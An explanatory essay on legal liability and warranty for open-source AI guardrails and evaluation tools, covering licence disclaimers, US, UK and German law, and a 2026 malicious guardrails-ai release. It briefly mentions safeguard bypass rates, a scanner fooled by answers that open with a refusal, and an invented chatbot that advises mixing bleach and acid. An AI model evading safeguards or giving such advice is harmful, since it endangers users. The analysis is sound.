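# Liability and Warranty for Open-Source AI Safety and Security Tools

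## What the tools are, how they fail and who is involved

Open-source AI safety and security tools are programs and small models that anyone may download for free to protect or test an AI system. Companies put them in front of customer-service chatbots, run them before a launch, and build them into software they sell. Developers release the tools under an open-source licence, which gives the public permission to use, study, change and share the software. Nearly every open-source licence contains a disclaimer that the tool comes "as is", without a warranty, and that its developers accept no liability if it fails. A warranty is a promise, stated or implied by law, that something supplied has a certain quality. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone for a loss. When a tool fails and someone is harmed, the disclaimer only partly settles who pays, because the harmed person may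 never have seen the licence or agreed to it.

### Guardrails, scanners and evaluation tools

A guardrail is software or a small model that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags any that break a policy. The AI system is usually a language model, which produces text in response to text.

One widely used example is Guardrails AI, which a company of the same name maintains. Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*, the project's page on a public download site, shows how a developer assembles a "guard" from ready-made checks, or validators. The sample guard checks for competitors' names and toxic language. It passes a proverb about an apple a day but rejects a rude sentence announcing a new Apple phone, which fails both checks. The developer sets the threshold for the toxicity check, 0.5 in the sample, so two companies using the same free tool can get quite different protection.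 The security company Snyk's health report on the package, *guardrails-ai*, lists its licence as Apache 2.0, one of the standard open-source licences.

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, also under Apache 2.0. It can run checks at five points: the user's message, the course of the dialogue, the documents the system looks up, the outside tools the model calls, and the finished answer. Again the developer decides which checks to switch on, and with none on, the software in effect forwards every request to the model. NVIDIA warns that the ready-made checks may not suit a particular live product, and leaves developers to determine whether they do.

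Other guardrails are themselves models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that runs on a single graphics processor. It sorts prompts and answers, in text and images, into hazard categories that Meta fixed when it trained the model. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists the licence as the Llama 4 Community License, which contains Meta's own terms and is not a standard open-source licence. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the company using the model instead writes a policy in ordinary prose, and the model judges each message against it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends the model for this task, and OpenAI releases it under Apache 2.0 together with a usage policy. If the model lets something through, the fault may lie in OpenAI's model or in the policy the company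 wrote.

Evaluation tools test an AI system for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or security weaknesses and report the results. Unlike guardrails, they don't intercept messages between the customer and the chatbot. Those that look for security weaknesses are called security scanners. One of these is garak, an Apache-licensed tool from NVIDIA that sends a model batches of hostile prompts and records how often the attacks work. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute publishes under the equally permissive MIT licence, is a framework for writing and running tests of what a model can do, including dangerous things. Evaluation tools and guardrails overlap, since NeMo Guardrails includes its own evaluation command.

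### Four kinds of failure

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and in practice that share is never zero. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said his group had stumbled on a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. That figure applies to deliberate attacks, not to everyday customers who phrase a dangerous question innocently. When a guardrail is free to download, attackers can practise on the same one that a company uses. Several experts warned Nolan that OpenAI's release might give companies a false sense of security, although some of them still thought that publishing was worth the risk.

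A guardrail can also fail by blocking something harmless. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, by the software company Red Hat, includes a sample configuration that stops personal data from reaching the model, and so it blocks the message "My name is John Smith". It also blocks any message that contains the word "password" or "token". That may suit an internal engineering assistant, but on a shop's website it would block customers who have forgotten a password or want to spend a gift token. False alarms mostly lose sales and frustrate users, but they can do more serious harm if a guardrail cuts off somebody who is describing an emergency.

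An evaluation tool can also report a wrong result. Suppose a scanner counts an answer as safe whenever it opens with an apology and a refusal. A model that opens this way but then gives the dangerous instructions will pass. Any harm would come after the test, when a company believes the score and decides to launch the product. NVIDIA itself calls the evaluation of conversational systems "a complex task and still an open research question", so a wrong score does not necessarily mean that anyone was careless.

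Finally, an attacker can get in through the tool itself. A guardrail often runs on machines that hold passwords and access keys for a company's other systems, and anyone who controls the guardrail's code can try to steal them. A user can lose everything on the machine this way, even if the guardrail rarely misses harmful text.

### The malicious guardrails-ai release of 11 May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, of Guardrails AI's package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which developers install Python software. The incident is catalogued as CVE-2026-45758 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 in *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

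Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, a security company's summary of the maintainers' own account, reports that somebody stole a Guardrails AI employee's access token for GitHub, where the project keeps its source code. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of Guardrails AI's code repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets the company used for publishing, and the attacker used them to publish the new version. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), an early analysis by another security company, found that the attacker had neither changed the package's public source code nor used its normal release process. A user who read the code on GitHub that evening would probably have found nothing wrong.

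The malicious code was about fifteen undisguised lines at the end of one file. When an application loaded the package on a Linux machine, the code downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it. Installing the package did not trigger the code, so a company that tested new packages only by installing them in an isolated environment would have missed the attack. SafeDep could not recover the second program. Google's open-source security team, in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), described the malware as a worm that steals credentials and then spreads to every package those credentials can reach. The team attributed it to a group known as TeamPCP. Guardrails AI was a small part of that night's attack, in which SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages, most of them on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI.

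The release was available for roughly two hours, and outside researchers spotted it within about that time. At around 03:05 UTC on 12 May, a little over two hours after publication, SafeDep noted that PyPI had already quarantined the project. The quarantine also covered the clean versions, so for a while nobody could install guardrails-ai from PyPI, and even users who had never used 0.10.1 had to get the software from GitHub.

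The maintainers told users to go back to version 0.10.0. They told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential accessible from it, and search their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they had not created. The company also cancelled all keys for its own online services on 13 May. A repaired version, 0.10.2, existed by 5 June, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, the US government's record of the incident, lists it as an alternative to 0.10.0.

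The maintainers reported no requests to their infrastructure from the malicious version and no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. But the malware contacted the attacker's servers, not the company's, so the company's logs could not show what it took from users' machines. The advisory does not state how many users were affected or estimate their losses.

Guardrails AI has also had flaws in its own code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists two that predate the May 2026 attack. One, from 2024, let a malicious file run commands on the computer of whoever opened it. The other let anyone able to publish a malicious validator run code on the machines of people who installed it. The maintainers wrote these flaws themselves, whereas in May 2026 a criminal used a stolen credential to reach their users. Attackers have also turned other free tools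 against their users, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, which connects applications to many different models. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reported the latest case in October.

### From contributor to injured person

Several parties usually stand between the person who writes a line of code and the person it harms. A contributor supplies code to a project without controlling it, as when an outsider writes a validator for Guardrails AI's public collection. The maintainer, a person or organization, controls the project's releases and direction. A host such as PyPI or GitHub stores and distributes the software. An integrator builds the tool into a product or service for others. Red Hat, for example, includes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in its commercial platform OpenShift AI, and its customers need no subscription from NVIDIA. The deployer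 uses the finished AI system with its own customers or staff. The injured person may be a customer of the deployer or someone with no connection to it.

Real chains are more complicated than this. The check that blocked John Smith uses Presidio, a Microsoft detector, which runs inside NVIDIA's library, which is part of Red Hat's product, and Red Hat's customer can rewrite the rules the check follows. NVIDIA also lets developers call Guardrails AI's validators within NeMo Guardrails, so one free guardrail may contain another. One company may also hold several positions in a chain, as NVIDIA does by giving away the NeMo Guardrails library and supplying a packaged version that it describes as production-ready.

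Warning users about a flawed tool is hard, and so is recalling it. NVIDIA's library sends the company anonymous usage statistics, without user names or network addresses, so NVIDIA can see that people use a feature but has no list of users to warn. PyPI could stop new downloads of guardrails-ai 0.10.1, but it could not remove the copies already on people's machines. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, welcomes the model in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. Nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to have a serious flaw, either.

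### The retailer's chatbot

An invented case helps compare the positions of these parties. An online retailer of household goods pays a software firm, the integrator, for a customer-service chatbot. The integrator builds the chatbot on a commercial language model and adds a free guardrail downloaded from a public host. A small company maintains the guardrail under the Apache 2.0 licence and receives no payment from anyone. A volunteer contributed the guardrail's check for dangerous household advice, which the integrator leaves at its default threshold.

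A customer writes to the chatbot that bleach hasn't cleared his blocked drain and asks whether he should also pour in an acidic drain cleaner from the same shop. The chatbot tells him to go ahead, and the guardrail rates both the question and the answer as harmless. The bleach and acid react to give off chlorine gas, which damages his lungs and puts him in hospital.

The guardrail ran as its authors wrote it but failed to flag the chatbot's answer. No attacker was involved, and nobody had tampered with the software. If the guardrail had flagged the answer, the chatbot would have shown a fixed message referring the customer to a member of staff. The customer accepted the retailer's terms of sale when he bought the drain cleaner, but he has never heard of the guardrail.

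### Contract, negligence, strict product liability and regulation

Four bodies of rules could make somebody in the chain answer for this, and each starts from a different place.

Contract law covers the promises people make to each other and the terms the law adds to them. The retailer has one contract with the customer and another with the integrator. If the chatbot falls short of what the integrator promised, the retailer can claim against the integrator. The customer generally cannot, because a contract usually gives rights only to those who made it. Warranties and disclaimers are mainly matters of contract law.

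Negligence makes someone liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care towards a person to whom they owed it. It does not require an agreement between them, but it does require that obligation, called the duty of care. Without it, even sloppy work is not negligence. To win a claim against the maintainer, for example, the customer would have to show that the maintainer owed him a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused his injury. The argument would be about the maintainer's conduct, including what it tested, what it knew and what it told users.

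Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. This is often an easier claim for an injured person than one based on the maker's conduct, because they don't have to find out what happened inside the company. They must still prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused their injury. With a free guardrail, each of those points is open to dispute.

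Under regulation, a legislature sets duties, such as handling security flaws in a certain way, and a public authority can order changes or impose fines when a company ignores them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, is one such law. An authority could act before anyone is hurt, for example if a company protected its publishing credentials poorly but no thief had used them yet. Fines go to the state, however, so the customer with the damaged lungs would still need one of the other three routes to recover his loss.

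## What "as is" in a free licence excludes

An open-source disclaimer usually refuses warranties, which leaves the user without any promise of quality to enforce. It also excludes liability for damage, so the developers would owe no compensation even if they had done something wrong. If a court decides that the project's web page made a promise about the tool, the maintainer can still point to the exclusion of liability. The maintainer may also need the exclusion against a negligence claim, because negligence doesn't depend on a promise and refusing warranties doesn't protect against it.

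### The wording of three licences

The MIT licence, which covers Inspect, excludes warranties in one sentence and liability in another. In SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a public catalogue of licence texts, the first sentence supplies the software "as is", without any warranty, express or implied. The second frees the authors and copyright holders from liability for any claim, whether in contract, in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) or otherwise. Read literally, the second sentence would defeat a claim by anyone, not only by the user.

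Apache 2.0, the licence of garak, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, is more careful. Section 7, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), disclaims warranties and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate. Section 8 excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, but only liability "to You", meaning a person or organisation that exercises the licence's permissions. The exclusion protects every "Contributor", which includes the licensor and anyone whose code the project has accepted. Both sections apply unless the law requires otherwise or the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. Section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may require liability. Gross negligence is a lack of care well beyond an ordinary mistake.

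The GNU General Public License, version 3 (GPLv3), is the strictest of the three about sharing because anyone who distributes a modified version must also offer its source code on the same terms. Section 15 disclaims warranties as far as the law allows and leaves the user to pay for repairs. Section 16, which 7Links reprints in a device manual, excludes liability "to you" for damages, including losses that third parties suffer. An integrator that has compensated an injured customer would therefore struggle to recover that money from the software's authors. If local law won't give the disclaimers full effect, section 17 (GNU, 2007) directs courts to apply whatever local law comes closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability", unless a copy of the program came with a warranty in return for a fee.

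The licences also protect different people. GPLv3 protects anyone who modifies the program or passes it on under the licence. Under Apache 2.0, an integrator that builds a guardrail into its product and contributes nothing back is not a Contributor, so section 8 does not protect it from claims by its own customers.

### Express and implied warranties

Most US law on the quality of goods comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact, making a promise, describing the goods or showing a sample, if this becomes part of "the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty. Opinion or praise alone is not enough under the New York version in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*.

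The law adds implied warranties even if the seller says nothing. Under section 2-314, a merchant warrants that goods of the kind it deals in are merchantable, meaning roughly fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-315, which Justia's *2015 Delaware Code* (2015) reproduces, adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them.

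If these rules applied to a guardrail, merchantability would depend on whether it worked about as well as guardrails ordinarily do. Fitness for a particular purpose would require more contact between the two sides, such as a retailer telling a vendor that it sells household chemicals and asking which guardrail to use. A maintainer who has never heard of the retailer has no reason to know what it sells or that it wants help choosing.

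Under section 2-316 (DC Code, *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, 2019), a seller can normally exclude implied warranties by using the words "as is". A seller who doesn't use such a phrase must write a conspicuous disclaimer, and must mention merchantability to exclude that warranty. The MIT licence qualifies under both methods, since it uses "as is" and its disclaimer is in capitals and mentions merchantability.

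Publishing the source code does not have the same effect. Section 2-316 removes implied warranties for defects that an examination ought to have revealed. But according to the official comments, which explain the statute and which courts often consult, making goods available for inspection, as open code does, isn't enough. The seller must demand that the buyer examine them fully. Even then, a simple examination does not remove the warranty for hidden defects. An engineer could read every line of a guardrail's code and still need a test to discover that it would miss a question about bleach and drain cleaner.

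Express warranties are harder to disclaim. Section 2-316 makes a disclaimer ineffective if it cannot reasonably be read as consistent with the words that created the express warranty. According to the comments, this rule is meant to protect buyers from disclaimers they neither expected nor bargained for.

### Whether a free download is a sale or a contract

These rules may not apply to a free tool at all. Article 2 covers "transactions in goods", according to the University of Delaware's *Delaware Statutes*, and its warranty sections concern sellers and buyers. A sale under the Code transfers ownership for a price, but someone who downloads a free guardrail pays nothing and receives only permission to use it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, notes that lawyers still disagree about whether software is a "good". The official comments leave courts some room to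 extend warranties beyond sales, but their example is the hire of goods, which also involves payment.

A separate question is whether the licence is a bare permission or a contract. With a bare permission, the copyright owner tells the public what they may do, and nobody has to agree to anything. A contract requires the user to give something in return, such as a promise to keep the copyright notices.

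Lawyers often cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) on the legal force of open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer copied and modified some of its files without describing his changes or including the licensing information, both of which the project's Artistic License required. According to Stanford CIS (2008), the trial court thought that this could amount only to a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held instead that the requirements were conditions of the permission, so ignoring them could infringe copyright. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2008), it then sent the case back for the trial court to assess Jacobsen's chances of winning. The appeal did not test a disclaimer against a user who had suffered a loss.

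*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the case for the view that open-source licences are one-sided grants that don't need the user's assent. If so, a free download creates no contractual warranty for the disclaimer to remove, and the disclaimer is at most a notice. If the licence is a contract, the user can argue for a warranty but has also accepted the disclaimer. On either view, a user whose only complaint is that a free tool worked badly has a weak warranty claim.

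### A README that promises to block attacks

The best argument for a warranty would come from the maintainer's own description of the tool. Projects usually have a README, an introductory page of documentation, and many models have a model card, which describes their intended uses and test results. Suppose a maintainer writes in a README that a guardrail "blocks prompt-injection attacks", in which hostile text tries to override a model's instructions. Suppose also that a company paid for the guardrail under a contract that Article 2 clearly covers.

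The official comments to section 2-313, as the D.C. Council publishes them, help the company a good deal. It would not need to prove that it relied on this sentence, because a seller's statements about the goods normally form part of their description. A seller who wants to keep a statement out of the agreement needs clear proof. A general clause refusing "all warranties, express or implied" also cannot reduce the seller's obligation to supply what it described. *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide, includes technical specifications and product labels among common descriptions, and a README or model card is similar.

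The meaning of "blocks" is less clear. The company might read it as a promise to stop every attack, while the maintainer might have meant only that the software is for stopping attacks. The comments direct courts to read descriptions in light of trade usage, and people who work with guardrails know that every guardrail misses some attacks, so courts seem more likely to accept the maintainer's reading. Under that reading, the company could complain about a guardrail that never ran its checks, but probably not about a single missed attack.

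A precise figure is riskier for the maintainer. If a model card gives a 97% detection rate on a named public test, that is a statement of fact that others can check. It would be false if the maintainer had tested a different version or invented the result. Even an accurate figure would not be a promise that the guardrail will catch 97% of attacks on a retailer's website, where customers and attackers may behave differently. Calling the tool "industry-leading" is closer to the praise that section 2-313 leaves out.

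The maintainer might also invoke the parol evidence rule, which stops parties from using earlier statements to contradict a written contract they intended to be final. *Sales and Leases Outline* warns that this rule can exclude a statement that would otherwise have created an express warranty. But neither the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0 contains a clause declaring it the entire agreement, and a README often comes in the same package as the licence, so a court could reasonably treat the README and the licence as one set of terms.

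Warranty law generally assumes a sale, so a company that downloaded the guardrail for free would first have to persuade a court to extend that law to something close to a gift. The README therefore creates a fairly small warranty risk for an unpaid maintainer and a much larger one for a vendor that charges, although regulators may act against false accuracy claims by either.

An integrator can also turn the README's claims into its own warranty. OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* summarises *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977), in which the court held that a seller can give a warranty by bringing someone else's statement into the negotiations. An integrator that copies "blocks prompt-injection attacks" from the README into its sales proposal may therefore have promised more than the maintainer did.

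### Who is not bound, and what nobody can exclude

A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so the broad wording of the MIT licence can't take away the rights of an injured stranger who never accepted it. Apache 2.0 isn't worded to do so. US courts have sometimes found that a supplier owed duties to outsiders even when it had a detailed contract with its client. IAPP describes litigation over a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott, in which a judge found that its technology contractor, Accenture, owed Marriott's customers an independent duty of care. But Accenture had helped run the compromised systems for years, while the maintainer of a free guardrail may not know who uses it.

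Some laws also limit a disclaimer's effect between people who did agree to it. In the UK, section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents anyone covered by it from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. They can exclude liability for other losses only if the exclusion is reasonable. The section applies to notices as well as contract terms, so a maintainer can't avoid it by arguing that the licence is not a contract.

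Section 2 of the Act covers only liability that arises in the course of business, so a hobbyist who publishes a guardrail is probably outside it. Net Lawman's *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* also notes an exception for contracts relating to intellectual property rights, but under the Act that exception applies only so far as a contract concerns the creation or transfer of such a right. A court could therefore apply it to the permission to copy the software and still review the clause on liability. For businesses dealing with consumers, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, *Bar on exclusion or restriction of negligence liability*, contains the same ban on excluding liability for negligent death or injury. Neither section 2 nor section 65 creates liability, so an injured person who sues for negligence must still prove it.

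German law is stricter about the "as is" clause but quite generous to the person giving the software away. Under its rules on standard terms, clauses that one side writes for use in many contracts cannot exclude liability for intentional harm, gross negligence or negligent injury to a person's life, body or health. German courts largely apply these rules to contracts between businesses too, according to the law firm TCI. The legal scholar Thomas Hoeren, in a paper from the Japanese software centre SOFTIC, concluded that the exclusions in an older version of the GPL were void.

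Without the clause, the maintainer may not be much worse off, because the general law then applies. ifrOSS, a German institute that studies free software law, reports that most lawyers apply the rules on gifts when nobody pays for the software. Under those rules, a giver is liable only for intent and gross negligence, and is liable for defects only after maliciously concealing them. If the user pays, the rules on purchases generally apply instead.

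In *Request for a new license review* (2025), a law firm acting for the city of Solingen observed that gift law protects a giver more than any valid contract clause could. A German maintainer might therefore be safer with no liability clause. The drafters of the Open Logistics License, a variation on Apache 2.0, instead rewrote the disclaimer to fit German law. One of them, Andreas, explained in *Disclaimer of warranty under German law* (2022) that they wanted the wording to be as explicit as possible.

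EU consumer law mostly does not cover free open-source tools. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers remedies when digital content or a digital service is not as it should be. It applies when they pay for the content or service, and often when they provide personal data instead. Article 3(5)(f) exempts open-source software if the consumer pays nothing and the supplier uses any personal data only to improve that software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free scanner that collected users' personal data for advertising would lose the exemption.

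The directive does not protect a business that downloads a guardrail, and it leaves compensation for damage to national law. A trader who is liable under the directive can usually claim against whoever caused the fault earlier in the supply chain. Recital 78, in the directive's explanatory introduction, rules out such a claim where the fault lies in a component supplied for free under an open-source licence. EU product liability law is stricter, since a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

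### Paying for a warranty

A user who wants a warranty can buy one, though usually not from the volunteers who wrote the software. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 allows anyone who redistributes the software to charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. The seller may make these promises only on its own behalf, and must indemnify the other contributors if its promises lead to claims against them. A company can therefore sell a guaranteed version of a free guardrail without making the volunteer who wrote one of its checks responsible for the guarantee.

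These purchases cover different risks. Support provides help and usually repairs, but not necessarily compensation for a failure. A warranty gives the customer a claim if the software falls short of the promised standard, although the contract may cap the amount. An indemnity may be worth most after an injury, but only if it covers injury claims. Software vendors often limit their indemnities to claims that the code infringes a copyright or patent, and such an indemnity would not help a retailer whose customer had inhaled chlorine.

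A buyer can require a supplier to remain liable for its product even if it contains open-source parts, as in a sample clause in Law Insider's *Liability and Warranty*. Under that clause, the supplier must examine those parts for faults before first using them and keep examining them afterwards. It must also repair defects at its own cost, unless the open-source licence forbids this. For a guardrail, the buyer could add a maximum miss rate on an agreed set of test prompts. Without a measure like this, the two sides could disagree about whether one missed prompt was a defect.

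Payment alone does not guarantee useful promises, however. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticises AI developers for advertising their products in grand terms and then disclaiming almost everything in the contract. It calls for mandatory warranties on matters such as accuracy, safety and reliability. The case for such a rule is much stronger when a vendor charges for an application than when a volunteer gives one away, because the vendor can include the cost of the warranties in its price.

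### Proposals to change Apache 2.0 for models

Apache 2.0 dates from 2004 and was written for software, not for models that generate text or judgments. Chae and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were under Apache 2.0 and 63 were under MIT. They argue that these licences suit models poorly because they leave no room to restrict harmful uses, and because copyright may not protect a model's weights (its parameters). They mistakenly cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the point that users need not accept the licence, but section 9 of GPLv3 is the one that deals with acceptance.

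Their revised licence keeps the disclaimers nearly intact and extends them to a model's outputs. The user must also acknowledge that the model is a statistical tool and may generate false or biased content. New sections require compliance with a use policy, disclaim any warranty about the training data, and make the user indemnify the licensor for certain claims about where and how the model is used. The indemnity goes well beyond "as is", since a user could have to pay the licensor's legal costs.

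A guardrail model's output is its verdict that a message is safe or unsafe, and the revision would make clear that this verdict comes without a warranty. It might not change many cases, because section 8 of Apache 2.0 already covers damage from "the use or inability to use the Work". But if copyright does not protect the weights, users may not need the licence's permission, and the developer would have to find another way to show that they agreed to its terms. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

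They also want model cards to include much more specific safety information, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Their template calls the card a disclosure, not a guarantee. Under the official comments on express warranties, that label might not be enough to avoid creating a warranty, at least if someone sells the model. The more precisely a developer describes what its model does, the more easily a buyer can show that the description was wrong.

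Some companies have already adapted Apache 2.0 in smaller ways. Wind River's *Health-Related Additional Disclaimer of Warranty and Limitation of Liability* also disclaims any warranty about the results of relying on the code, and states that the code does not replace a health care provider's standard practice. Liquid AI's *LFM License* ends free commercial use once a company's annual revenue exceeds $10 million, so larger businesses must negotiate a licence, and perhaps a warranty with it.

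### The disclaimer in the retailer's case

The volunteer who wrote the check for dangerous household advice is a Contributor under Apache 2.0, and the small company that maintains the guardrail is the licensor. Section 8 protects both from claims by the integrator, which used the tool under that licence. If the integrator has to compensate the retailer, it probably can't recover the money from either of them. In Germany, it would have to show intent or gross negligence, and missing a question at the default threshold seems to be neither. In the UK, it could argue that the maintainer's exclusion was unreasonable, but a business that took a free tool and never tested it on its client's products would struggle to make that case.

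Storing the file does not by itself make the public host a Contributor. The host would have to rely on its own terms of use, or on having made no promise to the people in this case.

The integrator cannot use the guardrail's disclaimer against the retailer, because it sold the chatbot under a separate contract. Its liability depends on what it promised and validly excluded in that contract. If the integrator's proposal described the chatbot as safe for customers buying household chemicals, the retailer may have an express warranty claim even though the guardrail came "as is".

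The retailer's legal position against the maintainer depends partly on who runs the software. If the retailer installed a copy on its own servers, it used the permissions in the licence, and section 8 applies to it. If the integrator ran the chatbot and the retailer only connected its website to it, the retailer may never have used those permissions. Section 8 would then not bar the retailer's claim, but the retailer would have no contract with the maintainer and no warranty to enforce.

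In the UK, the retailer's terms of sale could not exclude its liability for injuring the customer through negligence. The customer accepted no terms from the maintainer or the volunteer, so the disclaimer does not bind him. They also promised him nothing, so any claim against them would have to rest on negligence or product liability.

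## When the author of a free tool owes a duty of care

To win a negligence claim against the people who wrote the guardrail, the customer who inhaled chlorine must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and a kind of harm that the law compensates. The duty comes first because, without one, a court won't consider how well the maintainer tested the guardrail.

The customer could establish a duty of care more easily against the retailer and the integrator than against the maintainer or the volunteer. The retailer sold him the drain cleaner and advised him on using it, and a shop ordinarily has to take care when it gives such advice. The integrator chose the guardrail for a fee and knew what the retailer sold, so a court could fairly readily extend its duty to the retailer's customers. The maintainer is more remote because it offered the guardrail to everyone and had no dealings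 with any of its users. The volunteer who wrote the check for household advice is even more remote.

Courts also distinguish between injuring people and failing to protect them. People generally have to take care not to hurt others, but they don't have to protect strangers from dangers that come from elsewhere. When a guardrail misses a dangerous answer, the danger comes from the chemicals and the chatbot, and the customer would usually have been no safer if nobody had written the guardrail. Someone suing over the missed answer therefore has to show a special reason why the maintainer had to protect anyone. Installing a release that contains malicious code does create a new danger, but someone suing over it has to deal with the fact that a criminal wrote the code.

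### The argument from a voluntary undertaking

One such reason is that the defendant had already begun to protect someone. The rule appears in sections 323 and 324A of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a summary of US case law that many state courts follow. Section 323 covers harm to the person who receives a protective service, and section 324A covers harm to a third person, such as the retailer's customer. Both apply to services rendered "gratuitously or for consideration", so a maintainer can't defeat the argument just because the tool was free.

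Against the maintainer of a free guardrail, the argument under section 324A has five premises:

1. The maintainer undertook to render a service to the businesses that use the guardrail.
2. The maintainer should have recognised that other people, such as those businesses' customers, needed the service for their protection.
3. The maintainer failed to take reasonable care in performing it.
4. The carelessness increased the risk of harm, or the maintainer had taken over a duty that the business owed its customers, or the harm came about because the business or the customer relied on the undertaking.
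5. The customer suffered physical harm as a result.

The need for protection is easy to show, because protecting people is almost a guardrail's only purpose. Carelessness depends on the evidence, and a maintainer who ignored three reports that the guardrail lets through questions about mixing cleaning products is in a much worse position than one who never heard of the problem. The Restatement uses "physical harm" to mean bodily injury and damage to land or objects, so the term covers the customer's damaged lungs but not a company's stolen passwords.

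Reliance is the most promising of the fourth premise's three alternatives. Increased risk is hard to show because many courts compare the risk with what it would have been if the defendant had done nothing, and a guardrail that misses a message usually leaves people no worse off than having no guardrail. A maintainer who has never heard of the retailer is also unlikely to have taken over its duty to its customers, since that would require some kind of handover. For reliance, the retailer's own conduct can count as well as the customer's. It could be enough that the retailer stopped having staff review answers about chemicals because it thought the guardrail would catch the dangerous ones.

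In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a vessel ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it ran one and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. This duty applied even though nobody had paid for the service and the Coast Guard didn't know which ships were using it.

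### Whether publishing code is an undertaking

The weakest premise is that the maintainer undertook a service. The Coast Guard operated the light, but a maintainer who publishes a guardrail doesn't install it for the retailer, choose its threshold or monitor the messages. The integrator does those things, using a copy of the code that it can change freely. On this view, publishing code is more like publishing a manual than operating a safety service.

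US courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do with a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The case only partly helps a maintainer because the publisher hadn't written the book, while a maintainer usually wrote or at least approved the code.

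The Apache 2.0 licence doesn't bind the injured customer, but it leaves users to judge the software for themselves, which is evidence that the maintainer didn't take on responsibility for protecting the customer.

Another objection is that the author neither knows nor controls the users. An author who doesn't know that a retailer sells bleach can't judge which misses are dangerous, and one who has no list of users can't warn them. The author could also face claims from an unlimited number of people. *Indian Towing* answers the objection about knowledge, since sailors are anonymous too, but not the one about control.

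English courts are, if anything, less willing to impose a duty on someone whose attempt to help fails. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers put up a warning sign beside an icy road after an accident and took it away when they left. Another driver then skidded, and two people died. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed the drivers no duty, because they had left the road no more dangerous than they had found it. The court would have treated the case differently if the officers had known, or ought to have known, that their arrival stopped somebody else from warning drivers. The situation is similar when a business drops its own checks because it has installed a guardrail, but the maintainer would have to know, or have reason to know, that the business had done so.

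The argument from undertakings therefore seems likely to fail against someone who merely publishes a guardrail without making any particular promise about it. It is much stronger when a maintainer runs the guardrail as an online service that receives each message and returns a verdict, even if the service is free. The argument also works for narrower promises. If a project invites users to join a mailing list for urgent security warnings, and they stop looking for warnings elsewhere, the project may have to take care over sending them, though that wouldn't make it responsible for every message its guardrail misses.

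### Losses of money alone

Most businesses that suffer from a faulty guardrail will lose only money. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant in negligence generally can't recover a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't result from injury to them or damage to their property. The English Court of Appeal applied this distinction in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), where a contractor's workers carelessly cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory could recover for damage to the metal already in its furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not for the profit on the batches it couldn't melt while the power was off.

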